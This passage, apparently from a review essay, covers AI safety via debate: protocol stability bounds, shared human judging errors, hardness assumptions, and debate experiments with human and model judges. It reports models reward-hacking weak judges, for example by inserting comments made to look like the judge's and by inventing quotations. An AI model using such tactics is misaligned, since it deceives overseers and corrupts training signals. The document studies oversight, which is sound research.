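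Bob picks each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false sub-claims would reverse it, so their weights add up to at least 1. Bob therefore picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this sensitivity equals the ρ in their definition of stability.

The organisers set the highest permitted sensitivity in advance. With a limit of 4, Alice could defend a count of 66 papers but would lose immediately with a count of 65, for which the sensitivity is 65/16, or about 4.1. If the true count is 55, the assumption has majority support, but an honest Alice can't win with this argument and would need a more stable one.

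When Alice's claim is false, each level of the debate has a chance of at least 1/ρ of leading to another false claim, so Bob reaches a false leaf after d levels with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For a sensitivity ρ of 4 and a depth of 3, this minimum is 1/64, at which a single debate would usually miss the error. The chance that n debates all miss it is at most (63/64)ⁿ, which falls to 5% after about 190 debates. Each debate uses one human judgement, so this takes about 190 judgements, whereas checking every leaf of a tree with 99 sub-claims at each split would take 970,299.

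This advantage disappears if every sub-claim is necessary. The sensitivity is then 99, and Bob's guaranteed chance of reaching a false leaf is one in 970,299, the same as if he picked a leaf at random. Deeper arguments also require more debates. With a sensitivity of 4 and six levels instead of three, reaching 95% confidence takes about 12,000 debates.

The guarantee is also stronger than prover-estimator debate's. It applies to every question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, as long as Alice can find a sufficiently stable tree and answer the questions in it.

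### Why better rules would not help much

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can consult but not examine. Their checker sees the entire tree, has an honest Bob's help, can question Alice freely and may put m of the leaf questions to people. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every split, there is always another possible set of human answers that reverses the conclusion but changes the checker's probability of accepting it by at most m/ρᵈ.

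The proof relies on the fact that the checker cannot ask about every leaf. However it chooses leaves, it will seldom ask about some group of them that would reverse the conclusion if people's answers were different. In the example with a sensitivity of 4 and a depth of 3, being right 95% of the time takes at least 58 human judgements. Better rules might therefore reduce the 190 debates to 58, but no further.

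The result assumes that all the leaf questions are different, since a single answer would settle them all if they were the same. It also assumes that human judgement is a black box, which matters more. Some theorems show that a weak checker can verify an enormous computation with the help of a single untrusted prover and no opponent. But their proofs use the inner workings of the computation, and the theorems fail when part of it is a black box. Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods could work for human judgement, because someone would have to read the "code" that produces it.

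*How to Avoid Debate* shows that a single prover is enough in two situations. The first is when the answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements were wrong, which is again a form of stability. The second is when the judgements follow a certain simple algebraic pattern, but there is little reason to expect people's judgements to do so.

### Many weak foundations

A coherentist might welcome these protocols because they favour conclusions that do not depend on any single belief. Li and colleagues say people should be very suspicious of an argument that needs fuzzy human judgement at every step and would fail if one piece of evidence changed. The rules also suit arguments that the original form of debate handled badly, such as a diagnosis that is supported by ten symptoms and can still hold without one of them.

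But stability requires redundancy, which is different from coherence. The 66 papers need not support one another, since each could report a separate experiment. Support runs only upwards from the leaves, and a person judges every leaf that a debate reaches. These protocols are still foundationalist, though they rely on many weak foundations instead of a few strong ones. They work worst for the kind of argument Aristotle considered the model of knowledge, a strict proof in which every step is necessary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove their mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use debate for the rest.

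A circular argument can get a perfect score on the stability test. If Alice defends a witness's honesty by the accuracy of the witness's diary, and the diary's accuracy by the witness's honesty, each step has only one sub-claim, so the sensitivity is 1, the lowest possible. But the levels are numbered, so the argument must end at a leaf, where the judge decides without further argument whether, say, the diary is accurate. Alice wins only if the judge agrees with her, so the circular argument adds nothing to what the judge already thought.

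Even if the judge has no idea whether the diary is accurate, the protocol requires an answer, and the theorem treats that answer as correct.

### Errors that human judges share

Treating the judge's answer as correct is most dangerous when people share a mistake, the kind of error that Buhl and colleagues warned about. Suppose 20 of Alice's 66 papers contain a statistical error that every human reviewer overlooks. Only 46 papers then support the assumption, which is not a majority. But if her count is otherwise accurate, every check comes out in her favour and she wins all 190 debates, so running more would only make the developers more confident in the wrong answer.

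Stability at each split offers limited protection. If ρ is 4, a 1% chance of error in every sub-claim can become a 4% chance of error in the claim above them. This can repeat at every level, so after three levels the chance of error in the original claim could reach 64% in the worst case, where the errors fall where they do the most damage. Keeping the bound below 5% would require an error rate of less than 0.08% at the leaves, which would be hard for people judging difficult questions to achieve.

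The researchers acknowledge this gap. In 2024, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed as an open problem whether their results could extend to human judgement that is wrong on some questions. The 2026 paper on prover-estimator debate still lists systematic human error among the problems for future protocols to solve. The UK AI Security Institute has proposed letting Bob change a small fraction of the human answers, but this safeguard's guarantee holds only for debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't close the gap for real debaters.

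### Which results rest on unproved assumptions

Many results in complexity theory assume that some problem is as hard as experts believe, and in autumn 2026 AI systems overturned several such beliefs. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. On 28 October, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) discussed its refutation as the big news of the week. Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, describes an algorithm from an OpenAI model that solves 3-SAT with n variables in roughly exp(n/√log n) time. This is faster than the hypothesis allowed but still slower than polynomial time.

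The refutation does not affect the main theorems about debate, because none of them assumes that any problem is hard. The PSPACE theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, the dishonest side loses even with unlimited computing power. The theorem about prover-estimator debate measures Bob's work relative to Alice's, so it holds however much either of them can compute. The protocol of Li and colleagues requires Bob only to solve a standard optimisation problem and pick a sub-claim at random. Their lower bound counts questions to people rather than computing time, so it would hold even if P equalled NP.

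The RSA illustration depends on the unproved assumption that factoring large numbers is hard. Recht (2026), in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, explains that this is a separate question from whether P equals NP. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't settle it either, because the best known factoring methods already took less than exponential time.

Factoring has become somewhat easier in practice. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that in September Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt factoring software, which then factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 in ten days. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Rumours also circulated of a fast general method, but The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public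 confirmation of one as of 25 November.

With such a method, Bob could name a factor of RSA-2048 and win. The general problem would remain wherever flaws are much harder to find than to recognise. If P equalled NP, the problem would disappear in principle for arguments whose leaves a computer can check, because finding a flaw would never be vastly harder than confirming one.

Some of the proposed remedies need hardness assumptions. When Bob sets Alice a problem with a secret answer, she must be unable to tell it from the real problem, and disguising it normally relies on cryptography. *How to Avoid Debate* also covers what cryptographers call "arguments", proofs that are secure only against a cheater with limited computing power, and these usually rest on a hardness assumption too.

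Assumptions that a problem is computationally hard can fail suddenly. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Anthropic's AI found a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems that standards bodies had trusted for new forms of encryption. The algorithm is too slow to use, but the problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers. An oversight method that relied on a particular hard problem could fail in the same way, and the AI system under supervision might be the first to solve it.

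## Experiments in which people and models judge debates

The theorems about debate assume that the judge answers correctly at a leaf, so they cannot show how often real judges do. Experiments can measure this with questions whose answers the experimenters already know. Debate made judges much more accurate in some studies and no more accurate in others. Much of this difference seems to depend on whether the judge could check something, such as a pixel, a verified quotation or a test case, or had only the debaters' word.

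The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a consultant argues for one answer with no opponent. In most studies, experimenters assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%.

### Pixels and physics problems

In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues used a small image classifier as the judge. It had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. With pixels chosen at random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four. Two debaters who could see the whole image then took turns choosing the pixels, one to support the true digit and the other a false one. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

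These debates consisted entirely of checkable evidence. The liar could mislead only by choosing which true pixels to show, and the judge did much better even though the liar chose half of them.

It also matters whether the liar must name a false digit before the debate starts. A liar who has committed to 7 must find pixels that make the image look like a 7, while an uncommitted liar can watch which pixels the honest debater reveals and then steer the judge towards whichever wrong digit fits them best. If any wrong verdict counts as a win for the uncommitted liar, every strategy that wins with a commitment also wins without one, so requiring commitment can help the honest debater but cannot hurt when both sides play well. The same applies to arguments in words, where a debater who has not stated a whole case in advance can adjust the rest of it to fit whatever the opponent proves.

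At OpenAI in 2019 and 2020, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had people debate physics problems before screened human judges. The argument trees had about 30 nodes, and the debaters expanded fewer than half of them, so most of each argument stood only because nobody had challenged it. Some disputes at the leaves were over whether a claim deserved 100% or 96% confidence.

Those debates had narrowed to a single claim, as the method requires, but a judge could not check whether 96% was a better figure than 100% just by looking, as one can check whether a pixel is dark. The difference can decide the case. If an argument needs 30 independent steps and each is 96% likely to be right, the whole argument is right only about 29% of the time.

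### Verified quotations from a hidden text

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave human judges verified quotations to check the debaters' claims against. Each judge chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that the debaters had in full but the judge had not read. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the debating platform highlighted so that the judge knew they were word for word. Nineteen people took part as both debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team.

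Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The debates were also about two thirds as long as the consultancies.

Judges in this experiment could check quotations, but not the conclusions debaters drew from them. The researchers used only questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context, because a single quotation could otherwise have answered the question. The judge could therefore rely on the quotations, which were the leaves of the argument, but still had to work out what several of them implied together. Judges got 16% of verdicts wrong, so secure leaves do not guarantee a right answer.

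In 46% of the debates that judges decided wrongly, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped too soon, either after one round or immediately after changing sides, so neither debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning. These cases support Irving and colleagues' warning that a judge's feeling of certainty is a poor reason to end a debate. In 52% of the errors in consultancy, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent would have had a reason to point out.

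The scoring gave judges a reason to stop eventually. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. If a judge already gives the right answer 84%, another round improves the score only if it raises that probability above about 87%. An infinitist judge could use much the same rule. These debates could not have gone on for ever anyway, because the stories averaged 27,700 characters, and two debaters who always quoted as much as they could would have revealed a story of that length in about 55 rounds.

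When the debaters were copies of GPT-4 instead of people, debate did no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggested that the model was not yet skilled enough at either arguing or deceiving. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from model debaters on the same kind of question, again letting them quote from a story the judges couldn't see. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to win such debates, which also made the judge more accurate.

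In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer questions about stories from the same collection, even with evidence from the hidden text. This may mean that a debate needs more exchanges to be useful.

Another possible explanation for the successes is that the debaters, who had a text the judge lacked, helped mainly by finding the right passages. Someone neutral who did the same might have helped as much. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage in these experiments weakens when the judge can read the passage too.

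*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, a 2024 study from Google DeepMind, compared how accurately model judges answered questions with and without a debate. Some questions were about a text that only the debaters could see. Others were problems in mathematics, coding, logic or visual reasoning, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Judges did better with a debate than alone when the text was hidden. When nothing was hidden, the results were mixed, and debate sometimes lowered accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Debates about the hidden text gave judges both new information and quotations they could check, so we can't determine from this comparison how much each contributed.

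### Objections that a judge can test

A judge can have something to check even when no part of the problem is hidden from it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, a model judge sees a problem and a proposed answer and decides whether the answer is right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The researchers determined which answers were right using hidden tests for the programming tasks and known target grids for the puzzles.

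A stronger model proposed each answer and argued for it. The same model, acting as a critic, then said whether it agreed and made its own case. The baseline was a form of consultancy with the same proposer and no critic. Neither version made a model defend an answer it had not chosen, so consultancy was a fairer comparison here than in studies that assign the consultant a false answer to defend.

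The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge cannot earn a high score by approving every answer. They also reviewed the judges' written verdicts to see how often judges who got the answer right had worked through the question instead of summarising what the others had said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic, in points | Judge did its own checking: without a critic | With a critic |
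|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero, and the first falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

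Debate helped mostly by stopping judges from approving wrong answers. A good critic gave the judge something specific to try, such as an input that would make the program fail or a grid that the proposed rule got wrong. Judges in the three successful pairings tried it, while those in the other two tended to report the critic's disagreement as if it were testimony.

Weak factored cognition assumes that a person can verify each leaf, but debate also needs a judge who actually does so. The weaker judges in this experiment could often check for themselves when they heard only one side, but they did much less checking when they heard both.

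The evidence for this explanation is thin because the study had only five pairings. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it could have given even a diligent judge little help. The study cannot show which of the two problems mattered more.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. These debates were therefore one level deep in practice. They are good evidence that a capable judge can use one checkable objection, but they provide little evidence about whether an argument with many levels would narrow to one such objection.

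### When the judge has only the debaters' word

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, used neither hidden text nor test cases. Its 100 questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life. Each question had one true and one false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements, in three turns of at most 100 words, without verified quotations.

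The study assigned 507 people, about half of whom began with a mistaken general belief about the subject, to five conditions. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate on their question. Among people who questioned a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

So debate can help people who have nothing to look up. The help was modest, though, since random guessing would give 50% and judges given verified quotations in the 2023 study reached 84%. The two studies used different questions and debaters, so the gap between their results does not measure how much quotations help. The people who read debates also started below 50%, so they had more room to improve than the consultancy group.

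The judges had some idea of when a debate had failed to settle the question. After reading a debate, 61.3% of people were right, including those who later discussed it with others. Accuracy was 74.0% among those who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and excluded almost three quarters of the verdicts.

The results for model judges were less consistent. The table compares people with four of the models when the researchers had not told the models to hold any particular belief.

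| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were not statistically significant. The fall for Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model in the table, was significant and left the judge at about chance level.

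The difference probably arose because the models had already learned most of the facts in training. A debate could give them little new information, but it let a more capable model talk them out of a right answer. The results may therefore not apply to model judges in general. Oversight by debate is meant for cases where the judge could not have known the answer, and these debaters were not much more capable than the best model judges. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts in each subject confirm them.

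Some of the people judged in groups. The best method was a vote weighted by the judges' confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not reliably improve accuracy. Agreement among copies of a model adds little evidence, and in panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 it also put pressure on judges who were right, so discussion did some harm. The only judge whose belief fitted the truth gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the false belief adopted the right answer 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

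### Training debaters against a fixed judge

In most of these experiments, the debaters followed instructions but did not learn from the verdicts. The original proposal was to train debaters on the verdicts, which gives them many chances to discover what a judge fails to check.

*RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, a July 2026 research update, applied reinforcement learning, or RL, to debates about competition mathematics. One copy of a model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. Training on debates produced more accurate solutions than training on consultancy, but less accurate ones than training directly on the right answers. The critics also learned to win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. The published curves come from a single training run for each method, and the researchers call them signs of life rather than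 a firm result.

Google DeepMind ran a larger version in August. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Only the researchers had the right answers, which they used to measure progress, not to train the debaters.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its answers got worse. It learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's own reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then stayed near its peak. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between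 training without a critic and training on the right answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers who lack the right answers cannot tell when to stop training.

These judges could check a proof step by step. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. Kenton and colleagues then made it much weaker by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. Critics now invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed them. It could have caught an invented quotation by looking at the solution, which it had been given. In the reading experiments of 2023, the platform checked quotations for the judge.

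With this weaker judge, results were best when the solver could reply to the critic, worse when the debate stopped after the criticism, and worst with no critic. With the normal judge, the reply had made no difference. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, similarly found that extra rounds helped when debaters had begun to exploit the judge. Their debaters generated many attempts and kept those the judge rated highest, rather than being trained.

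This helps explain why rebuttals added nothing in the May study. A judge who tests the first objection has little use for further argument, though one who doesn't may need the other side to point out when it is false. However, the solver's replies relied on capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics, and the critics did not become more honest.

Debate also depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early trials without a word limit, critics wrote at great length and won almost every time because the judge favoured longer text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but a critic may need more than that to explain a subtle error.

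In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues gave the critic the right answers during training. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong quite well, but it improved only slowly when its task was to convince the judge of the true verdict. This is a practical instance of Alston's distinction, since a critic may correctly classify a solution as wrong and still fail to convince a judge whose verdicts are noisy or hard to change.

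These difficulties remain even when training follows the theory closely. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions and tested the method on long texts with checkable answers, but still report misaligned incentives.

### Circular and endless cases

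No published experiment appears to have tested how a debate judge handles a purely circular case or a debater who deliberately prolongs an argument indefinitely. The experiments have mostly compared judges who can check a lot with judges who can check less. In nearly all of them, at least one debater had real evidence to offer.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing circular argument. Models debated who was guilty in four short detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic: technical jargon, extra length, constant return to an early point, or a logical fallacy. Each of 369 people read one debate, without seeing the story, and chose a culprit. The tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that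 side was right or wrong. This may overstate the effect of such tactics in general, because the researchers kept only debates in which the tactic had already swayed at least one of six model judges.

Begging the question, or assuming the conclusion among the premises, was one of seven fallacies in the study. In one example, the argument is that an explanation shows an intent to mislead because it is dishonest, and is dishonest because it was meant to mislead. Together, the seven fallacies had an estimated effect of 7.1 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 18.0, so the combined effect might be zero. The study assigned only about 80 people to debates with any of the fallacies, far too few to measure the effect of one alone. The circular statements also appeared alongside real facts from the story, so a judge who noticed the circularity would still have had evidence, unlike a judge faced with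 an ungrounded web of claims.

The judges' focus was more informative. Of the 242 who explained their choice, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. Physical evidence is the part of a detective story most like a checkable claim. But the judges chose what to focus on, and physical evidence may have been clearer in the easier stories, so the focus itself may not explain the difference. People who correctly noticed which side was using a tactic chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for those who didn't, but only 88 people noticed.

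*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a debate system for questions on which a better argument could in principle overturn any position. The system records each debater's position as a graph in which support may not run in a circle, no claim may be stronger than the weakest thing it depends on, and an unsupported claim has a fixed maximum strength. In one philosophy debate, the model acting as adjudicator upheld a complaint that an argument was circular, so a model can make sense of the objection. But a single debate with no known right answer cannot show whether models make the objection reliably, or whether they also uphold it against harmless forms of mutual support.

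The best evidence on coherent falsehoods comes from a less prominent part of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Its debaters had to keep their claims consistent with one general picture of their subject. For example, a debater might have to maintain that supersonic aircraft never existed, and therefore that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research and that an accident in 2000 must have involved a test flight. All three claims are false, but they are consistent with each other.

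To test whether correcting one such claim would correct the others, the researchers had some people read a debate about one claim and then answer a question about another. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. They did about as well as people who answered the question they had read about, but their accuracy was also statistically indistinguishable from chance, which leaves open whether refuting one part of a coherent false account makes people doubt the rest. The false account was also not strictly an ungrounded web, because the opposing debater could contradict it with facts about the world.

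Endless argument has been tested even less, since every experiment ended its debates after a fixed number of turns or when the judge chose. In the 2023 experiment, only judges lost points for continuing a debate. This length penalty created some of the conditions for the stalling that Kovařík and Carey predicted, but nobody told a debater to exploit it.

A direct test of whether judges recognise an argument whose claims rest only on other claims would be easy to set up with a hidden story and verified quotations. Some dishonest debaters would have to support every claim with another claim of their own and never quote the story. Some of them would repeat earlier claims in new words, and others would always make new ones. Their opponents could quote freely in half of the debates and not at all in the other half. The debates without quotations would show whether judges can recognise such an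 argument when neither side can quote the story.

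## Experiments on how people judge circular reasoning and coherent stories

Experiments on AI debate have not shown judges a purely circular case, but psychologists have separately studied the two things that could make one persuasive. Some have tested whether people notice when an argument is circular, and others have tested how much people trust an account because its parts fit together.

### What people count as a circle

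People generally dislike obviously circular explanations. Corriveau and Kurkul (2014) note that adults and older children prefer explanations that add information over ones that restate the question, although circular explanations are very common in everyday conversation.

In 2002 the psychologist Lance Rips published experiments on what makes an argument seem circular, which separated three features that usually occur together. Suppose Ann says a restaurant is about to close. Ben asks why, and she says it is losing customers. He asks how she knows, and she says it must be losing them, because it is about to close.

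- **Repetition.** Ann makes the same claim twice.
- **Structural role.** The second use is in the same line of justification as the first, so the claim supports itself. If she had used it the second time to explain why the cook is looking for work, the repetition would have been harmless.
- **Grounding.** Ben has not agreed that the restaurant is about to close. If both of them had seen a notice on the door, Ann could have relied on the claim without defending it.

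Participants judged whether arguments were circular and whether they were reasonable. The two judgements depended on different features.

| Feature | Effect on "Is it circular?" | Effect on "Is it reasonable?" |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Strong | Clear |
| Structural role | Strong | Weak |
| Grounding | Very weak | Clear |

A debate judge therefore needs to answer both questions. People's answers to the first depend on the argument's structure but hardly on whether anything outside the argument supports its claims. Answers to the second do depend on outside support, but people answering it may treat harmless repetition much like actual circular reasoning.

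Both judgements also depended on repetition, which a dishonest debater can avoid or disguise. A repeated claim is much easier to notice in a short conversation than in a long debate.

Rewording also helps hide circular reasoning. *Tautological formal explanations* tested statements such as the claim that the archaeologist Heinrich Schliemann could speak at least 15 languages because he was a polyglot. A polyglot is someone who speaks many languages, so the statement explains nothing. People still found such statements less unsatisfactory than open tautologies, whether or not they knew what the label meant. *Measuring university students' ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies* suggests that circular arguments are hard to spot partly because they are deductively valid, so they can look sound at first.

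Who gives an explanation can also affect how people judge it. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, children tended to call a voice assistant's explanations good even when they were circular, but were evenly divided about a teacher's circular explanations. When the teacher gave the non-circular explanation, the children showed no clear preference between the two speakers. Adults may be less trusting. Such trust in a judge would favour neither side of a debate between two AI systems, but it could make the judge slower to reject an empty argument from either.

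*Reasoning Dialogues* reviews research on conversations in which people make claims, ask for justification and attack each other's reasons. It finds that judgements about who has the burden of proof depend on the structure of the conversation as well as on what the speakers claim. If the rules of a debate don't specify who has the burden of proof, a debater might shift it by choosing when to make claims and when to ask for justification.

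### Circular arguments that carry evidence

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argue in a series of papers that rejecting every circular argument would also be a mistake. *Circular arguments, begging the question and the formalization of argument strength* (Hahn, Oaksford and Corner, 2005) uses probability theory to work out when circular reasoning is good or bad.

*A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) distinguishes how convinced people are after hearing an argument from how much the argument changed their minds. "God exists, because God exists" is valid, and a believer will still be convinced after hearing it, but it changes nobody's mind. A debate judge should likewise give a debater credit only for how much the argument changes the judge's belief.

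Hahn and Oaksford also point out that justifications in science often depend partly on the claim they support. A standard example is the argument that electrons exist because tracks appear in a cloud chamber and these tracks are signs of electrons. Calling the tracks signs of electrons assumes that electrons exist. Someone could argue in the same way that a ghost lives in the attic because people hear footsteps there and the footsteps are the ghost's.

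Let H be the hypothesis, A the interpretation of the observation, and E the observation itself. If H affects E only through A, then

P(E | H) = P(E | A) P(A | H) + P(E | not A) P(not A | H)

and the same formula with "not H" in place of H gives P(E | not H). Dividing the first by the second gives the number by which the observation multiplies the odds on H. The figures below are invented, and both hypotheses start with a probability of 0.1.

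| | Electrons | Ghost |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the observation if the interpretation is right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of the observation if the interpretation is wrong | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Chance that the interpretation is right if the hypothesis is true | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that the interpretation is right if the hypothesis is false | 0 | 0 |
| Odds multiplied by | 16.3 | 1.1 |
| Probability of the hypothesis afterwards | 0.64 | 0.11 |

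The arguments differ only in the second row. Little else would produce the tracks, whereas old pipes and squirrels often sound like footsteps. The judge should therefore ask what else could explain the observation, and an opposing debater has a strong incentive to point it out.

In both arguments, the evidence comes from an observation that does not depend on the conclusion. Without the tracks, the argument about electrons would not support its conclusion. The analysis therefore does not justify an ungrounded web, which by definition has no outside support. But it shows that a judge who rejects an argument as soon as someone calls it circular could discard good evidence.

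*The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) reports experiments that tested whether people's ratings of such arguments follow the factors that matter in the theory. Hahn and Oaksford took the results as support for extending Bayesian accounts of reasoning to everyday argument.

Rips (2009), in *Argumentative Thinking*, doubts that probabilities are the best way to understand the fault in circular arguments, which seems to lie in their structure. Rips adds that a person's probabilities can follow all the rules and still be wrong. Someone who believes that old houses are silent would put 0.05 in the second row for the ghost and end up fairly sure that it exists. Rips allows that the two approaches might be combined. A debate judge could use the structure to see which claims rest on the disputed one, and the probabilities to see how much support is left without it.

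Experts also disagree about which arguments are circular. Hahn (2011), in *The problem of circularity in evidence, argument, and explanation*, reviews several recent complaints about circular reasoning in psychological research and asks whether circularity is the fault in each case. A debater who accuses an opponent of arguing in a circle may have to defend the accusation like any other claim.

### Jurors who decide by story

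Most false accounts include some real evidence and many claims that fit it, so they are not simply circular. Jurors regularly have to choose between such accounts. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed a story model in which jurors build a story of what happened, learn what each possible verdict requires, and choose the verdict that best matches the story, instead of weighing the pieces of evidence one by one.

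Pennington and Hastie (1987) say in *Explanation-Based Decision Making* that jurors accept the most coherent story, meaning the one that is most complete, consistent and plausible. Completeness and consistency are properties of the story itself. Plausibility connects it to the world, but only through what the juror already believes about how people behave. An article from the Geophysical Institute at the University of Alaska gives an example from this research in which jurors had to explain why a defendant had a knife. Upper-middle-class jurors tended to assume he had gone home to fetch it, which suggested premeditation. Working-class jurors more readily accepted that he normally carried one.

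In *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1986), people from jury pools individually decided a murder case. Those who chose different verdicts had built different stories from the same evidence, but did not differ in how they understood the verdicts. In a second study, people were more likely to say they recognised a sentence from the trial if it belonged to the story behind their own verdict, even for some sentences that had never been part of the evidence. A debate judge might similarly remember a claim as established when a debater had only implied it, so the judge should be able to consult the transcript.

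These findings left open the possibility that jurors chose a verdict first and made up a story to justify it. Pennington and Hastie therefore varied how easy it was to build each side's story. They recorded a 100-sentence summary of a real murder trial, with 50 statements for each side, and played it to 130 students. Each side's statements came either in the order the events happened ("story order") or in the order witnesses gave them at the trial ("witness order"). The prosecution's statements always came first.

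| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% guilty | 78% guilty |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% guilty | 63% guilty |

The same 100 statements produced conviction rates of 31% and 78%, depending on the order in which they were presented. Each group had only about 32 people, so the percentages are rough, but presenting a side's evidence in story order helped that side. A later experiment in the series found that people remembered the evidence equally well in every version, so better memory does not explain the effect.

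When both sides used the same order, the effects largely cancelled out and conviction rates were similar. This is encouraging for debate, where both sides can tell a story. But jurors who heard two stories were more confident in their verdicts than the other jurors, although Pennington and Hastie's model implies that a second coherent story should make jurors less certain. A rise in a debate judge's confidence may therefore show only that both cases were easy to follow.

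The story order was chronological, and the statements came from a real trial. An AI debater could choose which facts to include as well as their order, and training would reward the choices that won most often. The experiment does not show how large the effect would be if a debater trained this way chose the facts and their order.

### Evidence that shifts to fit the verdict

A coherent story can also change how a judge rates each piece of evidence. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, demonstrated this with an invented lawsuit. A software company, Quest, sued an investor, Jack Smith, for libel because he had posted a negative message about it online shortly before it went bankrupt. The two sides disagreed on six points:

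1. whether the message was well-founded
2. whether it caused the company's collapse
3. whether Smith acted out of spite
4. whether he broke a company rule
5. whether the law should regulate speech on the internet
6. whether the internet is more like a newspaper or a telephone system.

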